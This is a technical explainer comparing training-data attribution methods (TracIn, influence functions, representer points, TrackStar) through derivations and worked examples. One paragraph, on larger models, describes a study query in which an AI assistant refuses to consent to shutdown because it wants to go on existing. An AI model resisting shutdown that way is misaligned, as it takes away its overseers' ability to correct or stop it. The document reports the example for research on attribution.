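TracIn starts from the training run that took place. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal version in which each step uses one training example. The credit for an example z is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps on z:

Credit(z, q) = Σ [L(q; θₜ) − L(q; θₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t that used z

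In the lighthouse example, the first copy of the ferry timetable gets a credit of 2.77, the second copy 0.19, the encyclopaedia entry 0 and the travel blog −0.13. The credits add up to 2.83, which is the fall in the query's loss over the four steps, from 3.00 to 0.16 (the 0.01 difference is due to rounding). In the ideal version, the credits always add up to the fall in loss, but leave-one-out effects need not.

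Measuring the credits directly would require knowing every query before training and testing it after every step. Garima and colleagues replace the measurement with a first-order expansion, which assumes that the loss changes in a straight line over one small step:

L(q; θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(q; θₜ) + ∇L(q; θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

In plain gradient descent, the step on z is θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ), where ηₜ is the step size. Substituting this gives the fall in the query's loss:

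L(q; θₜ) − L(q; θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(q; θₜ)

TracIn adds up this quantity over all the steps that used z. If a step uses a batch of b examples, TracIn credits each example with 1/b of its own dot product. If the gradients of z and the query point in similar directions, the step on z also lowers the query's loss, and z is called a proponent. If they point in opposing directions, z is called an opponent.

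The approximation is good when the steps are small. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss over single steps. The formula is specific to plain gradient descent. Most optimisers used for language models rescale the gradient, which changes the step, and Garima and colleagues say the formula should change accordingly.

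**Using checkpoints.** The sum still requires the parameters at every step, and nobody stores those for a long run. The practical version uses the saved checkpoints instead:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(q; θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i

TracIn's checkpoint approximation assumes that training visited each example once between consecutive checkpoints and kept the step size constant between them. It uses the gradients at the checkpoint after the visit in place of the gradients at the visit itself.

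With this substitution, the two copies of the timetable in the lighthouse example get the same score, because they are the same text and so have the same gradient at any checkpoint. The score no longer reflects which copy came first and so taught the model more. Garima and colleagues regard this as an improvement in one sense, since another run would shuffle the examples into a different order. But the score no longer measures credit exactly. They also suggest reading the sum as an estimate of what z would have done if training had visited it at each of the checkpoints. On that reading, a user can also score texts that were never in the training data.

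The choice of checkpoints matters because a model learns different things at different times. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in a ten-class training set, then looked for those images by scoring each image's influence on its own loss. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one. They recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. After the loss has levelled off, gradients are tiny, and the final checkpoint alone can give noisy scores. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step sum better than the final checkpoint did.

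In the same search for wrong labels, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for both influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer. The result is more relevant to cleaning data than to tracing a query, because a mislabelled image tends to have a large gradient and therefore a high influence score on itself.

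### How the two scores differ

| | Influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How would the query's loss change if the example had a different weight and the model settled at its new optimum? | How much did the training steps on the example lower the query's loss in this run? |
| Parameters needed | The final ones | Several checkpoints, with their step sizes |
| Gradients needed | One per training example, plus an estimate of the Hessian from the training data | One per training example at every checkpoint |
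| Need for an optimum | Yes in the original derivation, no for the damped Gauss-Newton version | None |
| Role of the Hessian | Accounts for resistance from the rest of the training data | None |

TracIn doesn't need the Hessian because it attributes the change in the query's loss at each training step to the example used in that step. If a step on z lowers the loss and a later step on another example raises it again, TracIn attributes the full decrease to z and the increase to the other example. An influence function has to predict where the parameters would end up once the effects of all the other examples are included, which requires the Hessian.

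With one checkpoint, TracIn reduces to the step size times ∇L(q) · ∇L(z). The step size is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The influence function has the same two gradients with H⁻¹ between them. If the identity matrix replaces the Hessian, H⁻¹ disappears and the two methods rank the training examples identically. Damping has a similar effect, because as λ grows, G + λI approaches a multiple of the identity and the influence function approaches a scaled gradient dot product.

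Using the identity matrix ignores the curvature of the loss, which can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A training example with the gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the query's gradient, and another with the gradient (0, 0.5) has a dot product of 0.5. Dividing each entry by the curvature in its direction gives influence scores of 0.1 and 5. The second example scores higher because the rest of the training data constrains the second parameter much less than the first.

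Grosse and colleagues found that, in the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences by gradient dot product had no noticeable relation to the query, while those from EK-FAC clearly shared tokens with it. This is evidence for keeping the Hessian when only the final parameters are available, but it doesn't show how well TracIn works with several checkpoints. Both scores also grow with the length of the training gradient, so some later methods normalise it.

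### What influence functions found in larger models

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was a 300-million-parameter image model. Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used EK-FAC on four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They scanned at least 10 million pretraining sequences of 512 tokens each, a small part of the corpus. Even the largest of the four was far smaller than the leading models of the time.

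Their most consistent finding was that larger models' top sequences were more abstractly related to the query. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top two sequences shared few words with the query. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

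A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. The example given for the smallest model is a legal text about the clips that secure a lift, while the top sequence for the largest model solves a trigonometry problem. Simple facts were an exception. For a query about how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

A translation test supports the finding without requiring anyone to judge what is abstract. The researchers took the ten most influential English sequences for an English query and measured their influence on the same query in Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence increased with model size.

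There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Some of the published examples are not the top result. For a query about making paperclips, the one shown for the largest model ranked fourth. The researchers also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether that influence was real or an error. They checked EK-FAC on no language model larger than the smallest of the four, so part of the change with scale could come from differences in the approximation's accuracy. It is hard to see, though, how that alone would explain the translation result.

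Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries they plotted with the largest model, no sequence scored above 1. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data multiplied the probability of the output by about 2.7. For famous quotations, the top sequences all contained the quoted passage, but for ordinary outputs the researchers found no clear case of copying from the training data.

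Influence depended heavily on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various training sequences influenced the prediction of the name. Rewording had little effect as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name itself and not from the stated fact. BM25, which ignores word order, would give both versions the same score. The finding applies to influence functions around the final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues allow that a full training run could teach a model to generalise across word orders in ways the method misses.

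Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that influence and support came closer together as models grew and trained on more tokens, which fits the finding that influence shifts from shared strings to shared content with scale. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), however, has the subtitle "Data Influences Models Consistently Across Scale". The two claims are compatible if the same data moves small and large models in broadly the same direction while the few top-ranked sequences differ. If so, a small model could help a developer predict a dataset's overall effect, but it would be a poor guide to which individual texts matter most for one output of a large model.

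## What do representer points measure, and how do the four scores compare on one small model?

Influence functions and TracIn estimate how much a training example changes a prediction. Representer points split the finished prediction into one share per training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues showed in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the shares add up exactly to the prediction if training penalises large weights in the last layer and ends where the gradient is zero.

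### Deriving the decomposition

The last layer of a classifier or a language model is a matrix of weights W. It multiplies a vector of features x, which the lower layers compute from the input, and produces one number (a logit) for each possible output. The model then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that training minimises the following objective over n examples:

(1/n) Σ L(Wxᵢ, yᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

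Here xᵢ stands for the last-layer features of training example i, and yᵢ for its label. The second term is an L2 penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

1. At a stationary point, the gradient of the whole objective with respect to W is zero.
2. W affects the loss on example i only through the logits Wxᵢ. If gᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the logits, the chain rule turns the condition into (1/n) Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0.
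3. Solving for W gives W = Σ αᵢxᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λn). The last layer is therefore a weighted sum of training features.
4. Multiplying by the features x_q of the query gives its logits: Wx_q = Σ αᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

Each term of the last sum is a representer value, a weight times a feature similarity. The weight αᵢ has one entry per possible output, so a training example contributes separately to the logits of "Norway" and "Sweden". The proof holds at any stationary point, not only at the best possible solution, and for any number of lower layers.

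The result adapts older representer theorems for kernel methods, which use a function called a kernel to measure how similar two inputs are. Those theorems show that, under certain conditions, the best-fitting function is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High Dimensional Models* shows that penalties other than L2 also work, including the L1 penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero. Its method measures similarity after projecting the features onto a smaller space.

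### What the weight means

With the usual loss, gᵢ is the residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct label's entry. If the model gives output j probability p on example i, the weight for j is (1 − p)/(2λn) when j is the example's label and −p/(2λn) when it isn't. So each example has a positive weight for its own label and negative weights for all other outputs. Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory if its representer value is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. The value usually has the same sign as the weight, but a negative similarity reverses it.

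In the lighthouse example, plain similarity could not separate three passages that all had a dot product of 1 with the query. Leaving out the constant 1/(2λn), their representer values for "Norway" are:

- 0.15 for the passage labelled "Norway" to whose label the model gives 85%
- −0.85 for the passage labelled "Sweden" to whose label the model gives 15%
- 0.001 for the passage labelled "Norway" to whose label the model gives 99.9%

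The gradient dot products for the same passages are 0.3 times these values. This factor comes from the query's residual, which representer points leave out. When there are only two possible answers, the factor is the same for every training example, so the two rankings agree, but they can differ when there are more.

A well-fitted example gets almost no weight because the penalty shrinks W towards zero and only examples with some error left counteract it. Yeh and colleagues describe αᵢ as the example's "resistance" to this shrinking. The size of an example's error matters relative to the errors of the others. A smaller λ makes all the errors smaller, but the formula also divides by λ, and the shares still have to add up to the full logit.

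The model may therefore have learned a lot from an example with a small weight. It may have fitted the example early in training and then kept the fit with the help of other examples.

In a language model, every token position is a training example for the last layer, and its label is the next token. A passage's share is the sum over its positions. For the output "Norway", only positions just before the word "Norway" have a positive weight. The ferry timetable never mentions Norway, so all its weights for that output are negative or close to zero. It can be excitatory only through positions whose features have a negative dot product with the query's. The score therefore favours shared wording, since a passage without the output word can hardly count as a proponent. Yet the timetable raised the probability of "Norway" from 5% to 80%. An effect like that would come mainly from the lower layers,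 for instance if training moved the features for Orvik closer to those for Bergen.

### Refitting a finished model

Most developers don't both use this exact objective and train until the gradient reaches zero. For an existing model, Yeh and colleagues freeze the lower layers and refit the last one with an L2 penalty. They train it to reproduce the original model's probabilities, because a last layer retrained on the labels might behave differently.

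This changes what the weight measures, because the residual is now the difference between the refitted and original probabilities, and the labels no longer appear in the score. An example gets a large weight when the penalty has moved the refitted model's prediction away from the original prediction, whether or not the original was right. To search for wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues used the first version, which trains on the labels directly.

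Refitting needs little compute. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it took about 7 seconds, and scoring all the training images for one test image took another 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds per test image for an influence function. The refitted model's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original model's.

Two models can produce nearly the same outputs with different contributions from the training examples. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, refitted one image classifier with four penalty strengths between 0.00001 and 0.1. Three different training images ranked first for the same test image across the four strengths. The original model doesn't determine which strength is right, so it's unclear whether the explanation applies to the original model or only to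 the refitted one.

Sui and colleagues also found that representer points often explain a class rather than an individual prediction. Four test images from one class had the same three top-ranked training images, in the same order. Each score multiplies a training image's weight by its similarity to the test image. After training, images from one class have similar last-layer features, so their similarities to any given training image are nearly the same. The ranking then depends mostly on the weights, which don't involve the test image.

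This finding casts doubt on the best-known example from the original paper. Yeh and colleagues looked at 12 test images of antelopes that a classifier had mistaken for deer. The same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for all 12. Those four showed antelopes next to larger animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". The labels are a plausible cause of the mistakes, and a user would want to know about them. But finding the same four images 12 times adds little support if the method tends to return the same images for a whole class.

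To avoid refitting, Sui and colleagues propose a local Jacobian expansion. They move the last layer one small step uphill on the training loss, from the trained weights W to nearby weights W*. A first-order expansion of the gradient around W* then expresses the way back as a sum over training examples:

W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; W*)

H is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the last layer, evaluated at W*. Multiplying by the query's features gives each training example an equal share of W*x_q, which doesn't affect the ranking, plus a term of its own. That term is close to an influence function for the logit, as Sui and colleagues note. In each of the three examples they show from a sentiment classifier, the two methods shared two of their top three film reviews.

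The expansion fixes both problems. The rankings differed between test images of the same class, and on the test image shown they stayed the same when the size of the uphill step changed twentyfold. The method found only slightly more wrong labels than the original, about 3% more on images and 1% more on film reviews after checking 40% of the data. But it is much less useful for splitting a prediction among the training examples. W* is close to W by design, so W*x_q is close to the whole prediction, and the method divides nearly all of the prediction equally among the examples. It also assumes that training has nearly converged, which is rarely true of language models.

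### Bringing in the lower layers

Refitting doesn't fix a larger limitation. The decomposition treats the features as fixed, even though the lower layers learned them from the same training data. Yeh and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to a hidden layer if we treat the lower part of the network as a separate model. This explains that layer's output, but not what the rest of the network does with it.

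Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, replace the feature similarity with a kernel of the user's choice. A generalized representer has the form αᵢ K(xᵢ, x_q), a weight that depends only on the training example times a kernel that compares it with the query. They consider three kernels:

- The last-layer kernel is the dot product of last-layer features, which gives the original representer points.
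- The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two gradients, those of the model's output on the training example and on the query, taken with respect to all the parameters. It therefore includes the lower layers.
- The influence kernel is the same product with the inverse Hessian in between.

They argue for this form with axioms, one of which requires that a training example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other prediction. They prove that every score satisfying five such axioms is a weight times a kernel. A sixth, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the prediction. None of the axioms involves retraining, so a score can satisfy all six without measuring counterfactual influence.

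With the neural tangent kernel, a weighted sum over the training examples can usually only approximate the model, so the shares no longer add up exactly. Fitting the weights is also demanding, and Tsai and colleagues could not do it for text classifiers with 1.6 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current language models. They suggest either taking the weights from the finished model's loss gradients or adding up the loss gradients during training. The second method did better when they removed examples and retrained small classifiers.

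A related decomposition needs neither a penalty nor a stationary point. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from the fact that each step of gradient descent adds a product of two vectors to a layer's weights. One is the input to the layer, and the other is an error signal, the negative gradient at the layer's output times the step size. After training, the weights are therefore:

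W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

W₀ holds the initial weights, xₜ is the t-th input in the training run and eₜ is its error signal. The layer's output for a query is W₀x_q plus the sum of the error signals, each multiplied by the similarity xₜ · x_q. This identity is exact for every linear layer, but it requires a record of every input to the layer during training. For the 320-billion-token training run of Chang and colleagues, the record for a single layer whose inputs have 4,096 components would take about 5,200 terabytes, at four bytes per component.

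How well representer points work on modern language models is largely unknown, because few published tests involve models that generate text. Yeh and colleagues briefly tried the method on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the language experiments of Sui and colleagues and of Tsai and colleagues also use classifiers. Irie and colleagues trained small generative models, on one book and on a set of Wikipedia articles, but they studied their own decomposition. None of the 12 methods that Schoenegger and Roth compare uses representer points. The attribution library *dattri* (2024) includes an implementation, so missing software doesn't explain the lack of tests. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* finds that the last layer is a poor place to measure influence in text classifiers, but warns that this may not hold for tasks that generate output.

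### One form for all four scores

*First is Better Than Last* writes influence functions, representer points and TracIn in one form:

score(z, q) = loss term of z × similarity of z and q × loss term of q

The loss term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output, and it is large when the output is far from the label. The similarity compares the model's representations of the two examples. Nearest-neighbour search has the same form, with both loss terms fixed at 1.

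| Method | Loss term of the training example | Similarity | Loss term of the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | Cosine or dot product of embeddings, or weighted shared words for BM25 | 1 |
| Representer points | Loss gradient at the output, divided by −2λn | Dot product of last-layer features | 1 |
| TracIn | Loss gradient at the output, at each checkpoint | Dot product of the output's parameter gradients, at each checkpoint | Loss gradient at the output, at each checkpoint |
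| Influence function | Loss gradient at the output, after training | Dot product of the output's parameter gradients, with H⁻¹ in between | Loss gradient at the output, after training |

When a model has several outputs, the loss terms are vectors, and the product becomes a matrix calculation. An example that the model fits perfectly by the end of training can still have a high TracIn score from earlier checkpoints, while its influence-function score and representer value are both zero.

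The table also shows why papers classify representer points differently. Deng and colleagues class them with similarity methods, while Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, list them among the gradient-based ones. Both descriptions are fair, because representer points use the same similarity as a nearest-neighbour search but weight it with a loss gradient.

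Representer values leave out the query's loss term, which helps when the model is almost certain of its answer to the query. In that case the term is close to zero, and so is every score that contains it. Yeh and colleagues computed influence functions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and for over 300 of them every training example scored exactly zero. Representer values still gave a usable ranking for those images. However, a representer value describes one output's logit rather than the loss, so it ignores how the competing outputs change.

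### A model with three training points

The differences between the scores are easiest to check on a model small enough to retrain by hand. Its prediction is w · x, where w has two weights and every example has two features. There are no lower layers. The training points are:

- A, with features (1, 0) and target 1
- B, with features (1, 1) and target 1.5
- C, with features (1, −1) and target 1.5

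Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors plus half the squared norm of w. Setting the gradient to zero gives 4w₁ = 4 and 3w₂ = 0, so w = (1, 0). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 3. The model predicts 1 for all three points, which is correct for A and 0.5 too low for B and C.

With this objective, a point's representer weight is its target minus its prediction, which is 0 for A and 0.5 for both B and C. The weighted features add up to w, since 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1, 0).

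TracIn depends on the training run. Suppose w starts at (0, 0) and training takes a single step of size 0.25 on all three points together, which moves w to (1, 0). Before the step, the model predicts 0 for every point, so the errors are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. TracIn multiplies each error by 0.25 and by that point's dot product with the query.

All the scores below concern the prediction itself, so the query's loss term is 1. If the query's target were the model's own prediction, the squared error would have a gradient of zero, and both gradient methods would score every training point zero. The last two rows show the change in the prediction from removing a point, so a negative number there means the point raises the prediction.

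| Score | A, query (1, 0) | B, query (1, 0) | C, query (1, 0) | A, query (1, 1) | B, query (1, 1) | C, query (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Representer value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TracIn | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Influence function: estimated change on removal | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.29 | +0.04 |
| Retraining: actual change on removal | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

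For the query (1, 0), cosine similarity ranks A first because A has the same features as the query. The dot product is 1 for all three points, so it can't rank them. But removing A doesn't change the solution, because the model already fits A exactly and the gradient of A's loss is zero. The influence function and the representer value both include A's loss term, so they give A a score of zero.

**Representer values differ from removal effects.** B has a representer value of 0.5 for the query (1, 0), but removing B lowers the prediction by only 0.3 because retraining changes the other weights. Without B, the solution is w = (0.7, −0.4). The weight of A rises from 0 to 0.3 and that of C falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which together give the new prediction of 0.7. A representer value describes how the current solution is made up, so it doesn't predict how the other weights will change when an example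 is removed.

The influence function estimates a change of −0.125 from removing B, but the actual change is −0.3. The estimate has the right sign and ranking but is less than half the right size. It uses the Hessian of the full training set, which includes curvature from B. Removing B also removes that curvature, so the weights move further than estimated. In linear regression with squared errors, dividing the estimate by 1 − x · H⁻¹x corrects this exactly, where x is the removed point's feature vector. For B the divisor is 1 − (1/4 + 1/3) = 5/12, and −0.125 divided by 5/12 is −0.3. The error is this large only because B is a third of the data.

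For the query (1, 1), C has a representer value of 0 because the dot product of its features with the query's is 0, yet removing C raises the prediction from 1 to 1.1. During training, C pushes the first weight up and the second weight down equally hard, but the second weight moves further because its curvature is 3, while the first weight's is 4. The two effects on this query's prediction therefore don't cancel, as they would if the curvatures were equal. With the inverse Hessian, the similarity between C and the query is 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12, and multiplying by C's error of −0.5 gives an estimated change of about +0.04. Correcting for a large removal raises this estimate to 0.1.

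TracIn misses the effect as well, since it uses the plain dot product.

For the query (1, 0), the representer values are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the TracIn scores are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Both sets add up to the prediction of 1. The TracIn scores match the decomposition of Irie and colleagues here because the initial weights are zero and there is only one step. The example weights behind the two sets of scores also produce the same w, so the totals agree for every query. The features of B and C add up to twice those of A, so weight can move from A to B and C without changing the model. Tsai and colleagues prove the general version: whenever the matrix of kernel values between training examples has no inverse, the weights are not unique. A language model has far more training tokens than last-layer features, so its last-layer kernel matrix never has an inverse. Adding up to the prediction is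 therefore no evidence that a set of scores measures what each example did.

TracIn gives A a quarter of the credit because the model predicted 0 for A at the start, and the step on A helped correct that. If the TracIn scores were computed from the final weights instead, with the same step size, they would be 0, 0.125 and 0.125, which rank the examples in the same order as the representer values.

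The leave-one-out effect of A is zero only while B and C are both in the training set. Without B, the prediction for (1, 0) is 0.7, and removing A as well lowers it to 0.5. With A as the only training point, the solution is w = (0.5, 0) and the prediction is 0.5, which drops to 0 when A is removed. The influence function can't capture these effects because it describes small changes around the full training set, where the gradient for A is zero.

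The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to include such cases. It averages the effect of adding an example over every order in which the examples can be added. A scores about 0.23 and B and C about 0.38 each, so A has a nonzero score even though removing it from the full set changes nothing. Computing the Shapley value exactly requires a model for every subset of the training data. Three points have eight subsets, and each additional point doubles that number.

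## Why do gradient scores go wrong in language models?

In a language model, an influence-function or TracIn score can depend more on the length of a training example, the wording of the prompt or the choice of checkpoint than on what the example taught the model. Chang and colleagues combined several proposed fixes for these problems in a score called TrackStar. A more basic objection is that the theory behind influence functions does not fit deep networks.

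### Documents with large gradients

The gradient of a passage is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradients. Passages that the model predicts badly, such as garbled text, do too. As with embeddings, the dot product can rank such a passage first for largely unrelated queries. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the dot product by the norms of the two gradients.

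Chang and colleagues tested this repair on all 365 million examples of their web corpus. Replacing the dot product with the cosine raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0.003 to 0.252. Many of the top results with the dot product were long and irrelevant. Akyürek and colleagues saw a similar effect with TracIn on mT5. Leaving gradients at their original length lowered the MRR by 0.33 with checkpoints from pretraining, but by only 0.03, within the margin of error, with those from fine-tuning.

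The cosine also raised the tail-patch score, from 0.04 to 1.95 percentage points. This is harder to explain, because the tail-patch score measures the effect of one training step, and an example with a large gradient should have a large effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that dividing by the gradient's length removes noise. Their optimiser, Adafactor, also limits the size of each step, which may be part of the reason.

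Unlike the dot product, the cosine favours examples that change the query's loss a lot relative to their effect on the model as a whole. It doesn't remove every bad result, because many weak matches in one passage can add up to a high score. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, the third-ranked passage was a website notice that repeated "only available in" followed by lists of languages that included English.

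### Facts the model already knows

The opposite problem is saturation. The gradient shrinks as the model's error shrinks, so a passage stating a fact the model has already learned produces almost no gradient on the key word in that fact.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths does not solve this. After saturation, the other tokens in the passage contribute nearly all of its gradient, so the cosine mostly compares the query with the rest of the passage. A small gradient on the query does less harm, because it shrinks every training example's score by the same factor.

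The proposed fix is to use checkpoints from before the model learned the fact. Akyürek and colleagues tested TracIn on facts that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Three checkpoints from early in pretraining gave an MRR of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for three from fine-tuning. Although the model seemed to learn these facts during fine-tuning, it had already been trained on all of Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences, so it may have been close to the right answers before fine-tuning began.

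Other results from the same experiments fit less well. For facts that mT5 learned during pretraining, the fine-tuning checkpoints should have been the saturated ones, yet they did better than the pretraining checkpoints, with an MRR of 0.64 compared with 0.54. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups of facts, partly because the facts learned during pretraining have 2.5 times as many correct passages per query. That difference doesn't obviously explain why the order of the checkpoints reversed within that group. On the other group, the earliest of the three pretraining checkpoints was also the worst, at 0.55 compared with 0.63 and 0.60. These results support trying several checkpoints, but not a rule that earlier is better.

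Chang and colleagues, who used only the final checkpoint, found signs of saturation for the most common facts. When a fact's two entities appeared together in at least 10,000 training passages, fewer of the top results stated the fact or mentioned the entities. For the query "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country: Germany", the top result was a listing for a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Some of the decline came from faulty queries, such as one that asked which country "City" is in. Saturation had little effect on the average query, since TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 for facts the model predicted correctly and 0.379 for those it got wrong.

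### Contributions that cancel out

Some parameters affect nearly every prediction. The clearest case is a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Suppose 1,000 training examples each push a bias by 0.01, 505 of them upwards and 495 downwards. The sizes of the pushes add up to 10, but the bias moves by only 0.1 because most of them cancel out. The bias contributed very little to what the model learned, yet it affects the score of every example.

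*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* measures this with a cancellation ratio for any set of weights W:

C(W) = Σ_c Σᵢ η_c ‖∇_W L(zᵢ; θ_c)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_c₊₁ − W_c‖

The numerator adds up the sizes of all the training examples' gradients at each checkpoint c, multiplied by the step size η_c. The denominator is the distance the weights moved between checkpoints. In the bias example, the ratio is 100.

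In a small convolutional network that sorts news stories by topic, the ratio was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the other weights. The total size of the gradients was similar for both, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of TracIn made it better at finding examples whose removal changed a prediction.

The ratio also differed by layer. It was 1,863 for the first layer (which holds the word embeddings), 2,019 for the second, 3,126 for the third and 2,966 for the last. The paper attributes this to later layers processing different examples in similar ways. The average cosine between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Similar gradients also make it harder to tell training examples apart.

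**TracIn-WE.** The proposed repair is to calculate TracIn only for the word embeddings. At one checkpoint, leaving out the step size, the score is:

TracIn-WE(z, q) = Σ_w ∇_w L(z) · ∇_w L(q), summed over the words w that appear in both texts

Here ∇_w L is the gradient with respect to the embedding of the word w. It is zero for any word that doesn't appear in the text, so a program needs to store only a few vectors per text, even though BERT's embedding layer has 23 million parameters.

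This looks like word matching, but it takes context into account. A word's embedding is the same wherever the word appears. Its gradient, by contrast, has passed back through all the higher layers, so it depends on the rest of the text and on the label. The paper illustrates this with invented sentence pairs that all contain "not". In the first pair, "I think he is very annoying" entails "I do not like him". The dot product of the gradients for "not" in this pair and in three others was:

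- 0.34 with a pair in which finding reading boring entails "I do not like to read"
- −0.12 with a pair in which finding reading boring contradicts "I do not hate burying myself in books"
- −0.05 with a pair in which "not" is part of "not only" and negates nothing

TracIn-WE can also compare texts that share no ordinary words, because BERT adds the same start and end tokens to every input. For two sentence pairs about disliking something, one phrased with "don't" and the other with "doesn't", these tokens alone contributed 1.15 to the score. For one of those pairs and an unrelated pair about a musician, they contributed −0.05.

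In removal tests on text classifiers, TracIn-WE clearly beat the last-layer methods. Akyürek and colleagues also found that the embedding layer worked best for TracIn on mT5, which generates its answers. Chang and colleagues did the opposite with TrackStar, using every parameter except the token embeddings, but they didn't compare the two choices.

### Optimisers that rescale gradients

TracIn's formula for plain gradient descent doesn't match the steps of optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor. These keep a running average V of each parameter's squared gradient and divide the gradient by √V before taking a step. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore move further than they would otherwise. With this change, the fall in the query's loss after a step on z is approximately:

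η ∇L(q) · (∇L(z) / √V)

TrackStar goes further and divides both gradients by √V. Suppose √V is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and the query's gradient is (5, 0.1). Training example A has the gradient (4, 0), and B has (0, 0.1).

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the raw gradients | 20 | 0.01 |
| Training gradient divided by √V | 2 | 0.1 |
| Both gradients divided by √V | 0.2 | 1 |

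Only the second row matches the step the optimiser takes, and there A still ranks first. Dividing both gradients amounts to dividing their product by V, which Chang and colleagues point out is equivalent to an influence function with a diagonal Hessian. This division therefore corrects for curvature as well as for the optimiser, which can reverse the ranking. Adam also averages recent gradients, so each step partly reflects earlier batches, and none of the three rows includes this effect.

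In practice, the correction gives a moderate improvement. When Akyürek and colleagues left it out, TracIn's MRR fell by 0.07 with pretraining checkpoints and by 0.04 with fine-tuning checkpoints, though the second difference was within the margin of error.

### Prompts built from a template

Fact-tracing benchmarks build their queries from templates, such as "[name] is located in the following country:". The template affects the gradient of every query, so passages that resemble the template can outrank passages about the fact itself. Chang and colleagues found that this happened even after the usual Hessian correction.

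Their solution is to mix two matrices:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

R_train records how the gradients of the training examples vary together, like the matrix that TRAK uses in place of the Hessian. R_eval does the same for the gradients of the queries. The template gives all the query gradients large components in certain directions, so R_eval has large values in those directions. Multiplying each gradient by R^(−1/2) then shrinks those components.

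Suppose the first entry of each gradient reflects the template and the second reflects the fact. The query's gradient is (3, 1), a passage that resembles only the template has (3, 0), and a passage that states only the fact has (0, 1). The query's cosine is 0.95 with the first passage and 0.32 with the second. If R is 9 in the template's direction and 0.25 in the fact's, each first entry is divided by 3 and each second entry by 0.5. The query becomes (1, 2), and its cosines change to 0.45 and 0.89.

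Using R_eval alone would exaggerate directions that are rare among the queries, and R_eval may have no inverse when there are few queries. Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the mixture reduces roughly the 1,000 strongest query directions out of 65,536. λ was 0.90 for a collection of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the web corpus, where longer passages have larger gradients. The method needs a set of queries of the same kind, or some other examples of what to ignore, so it is less suited to a single open-ended prompt.

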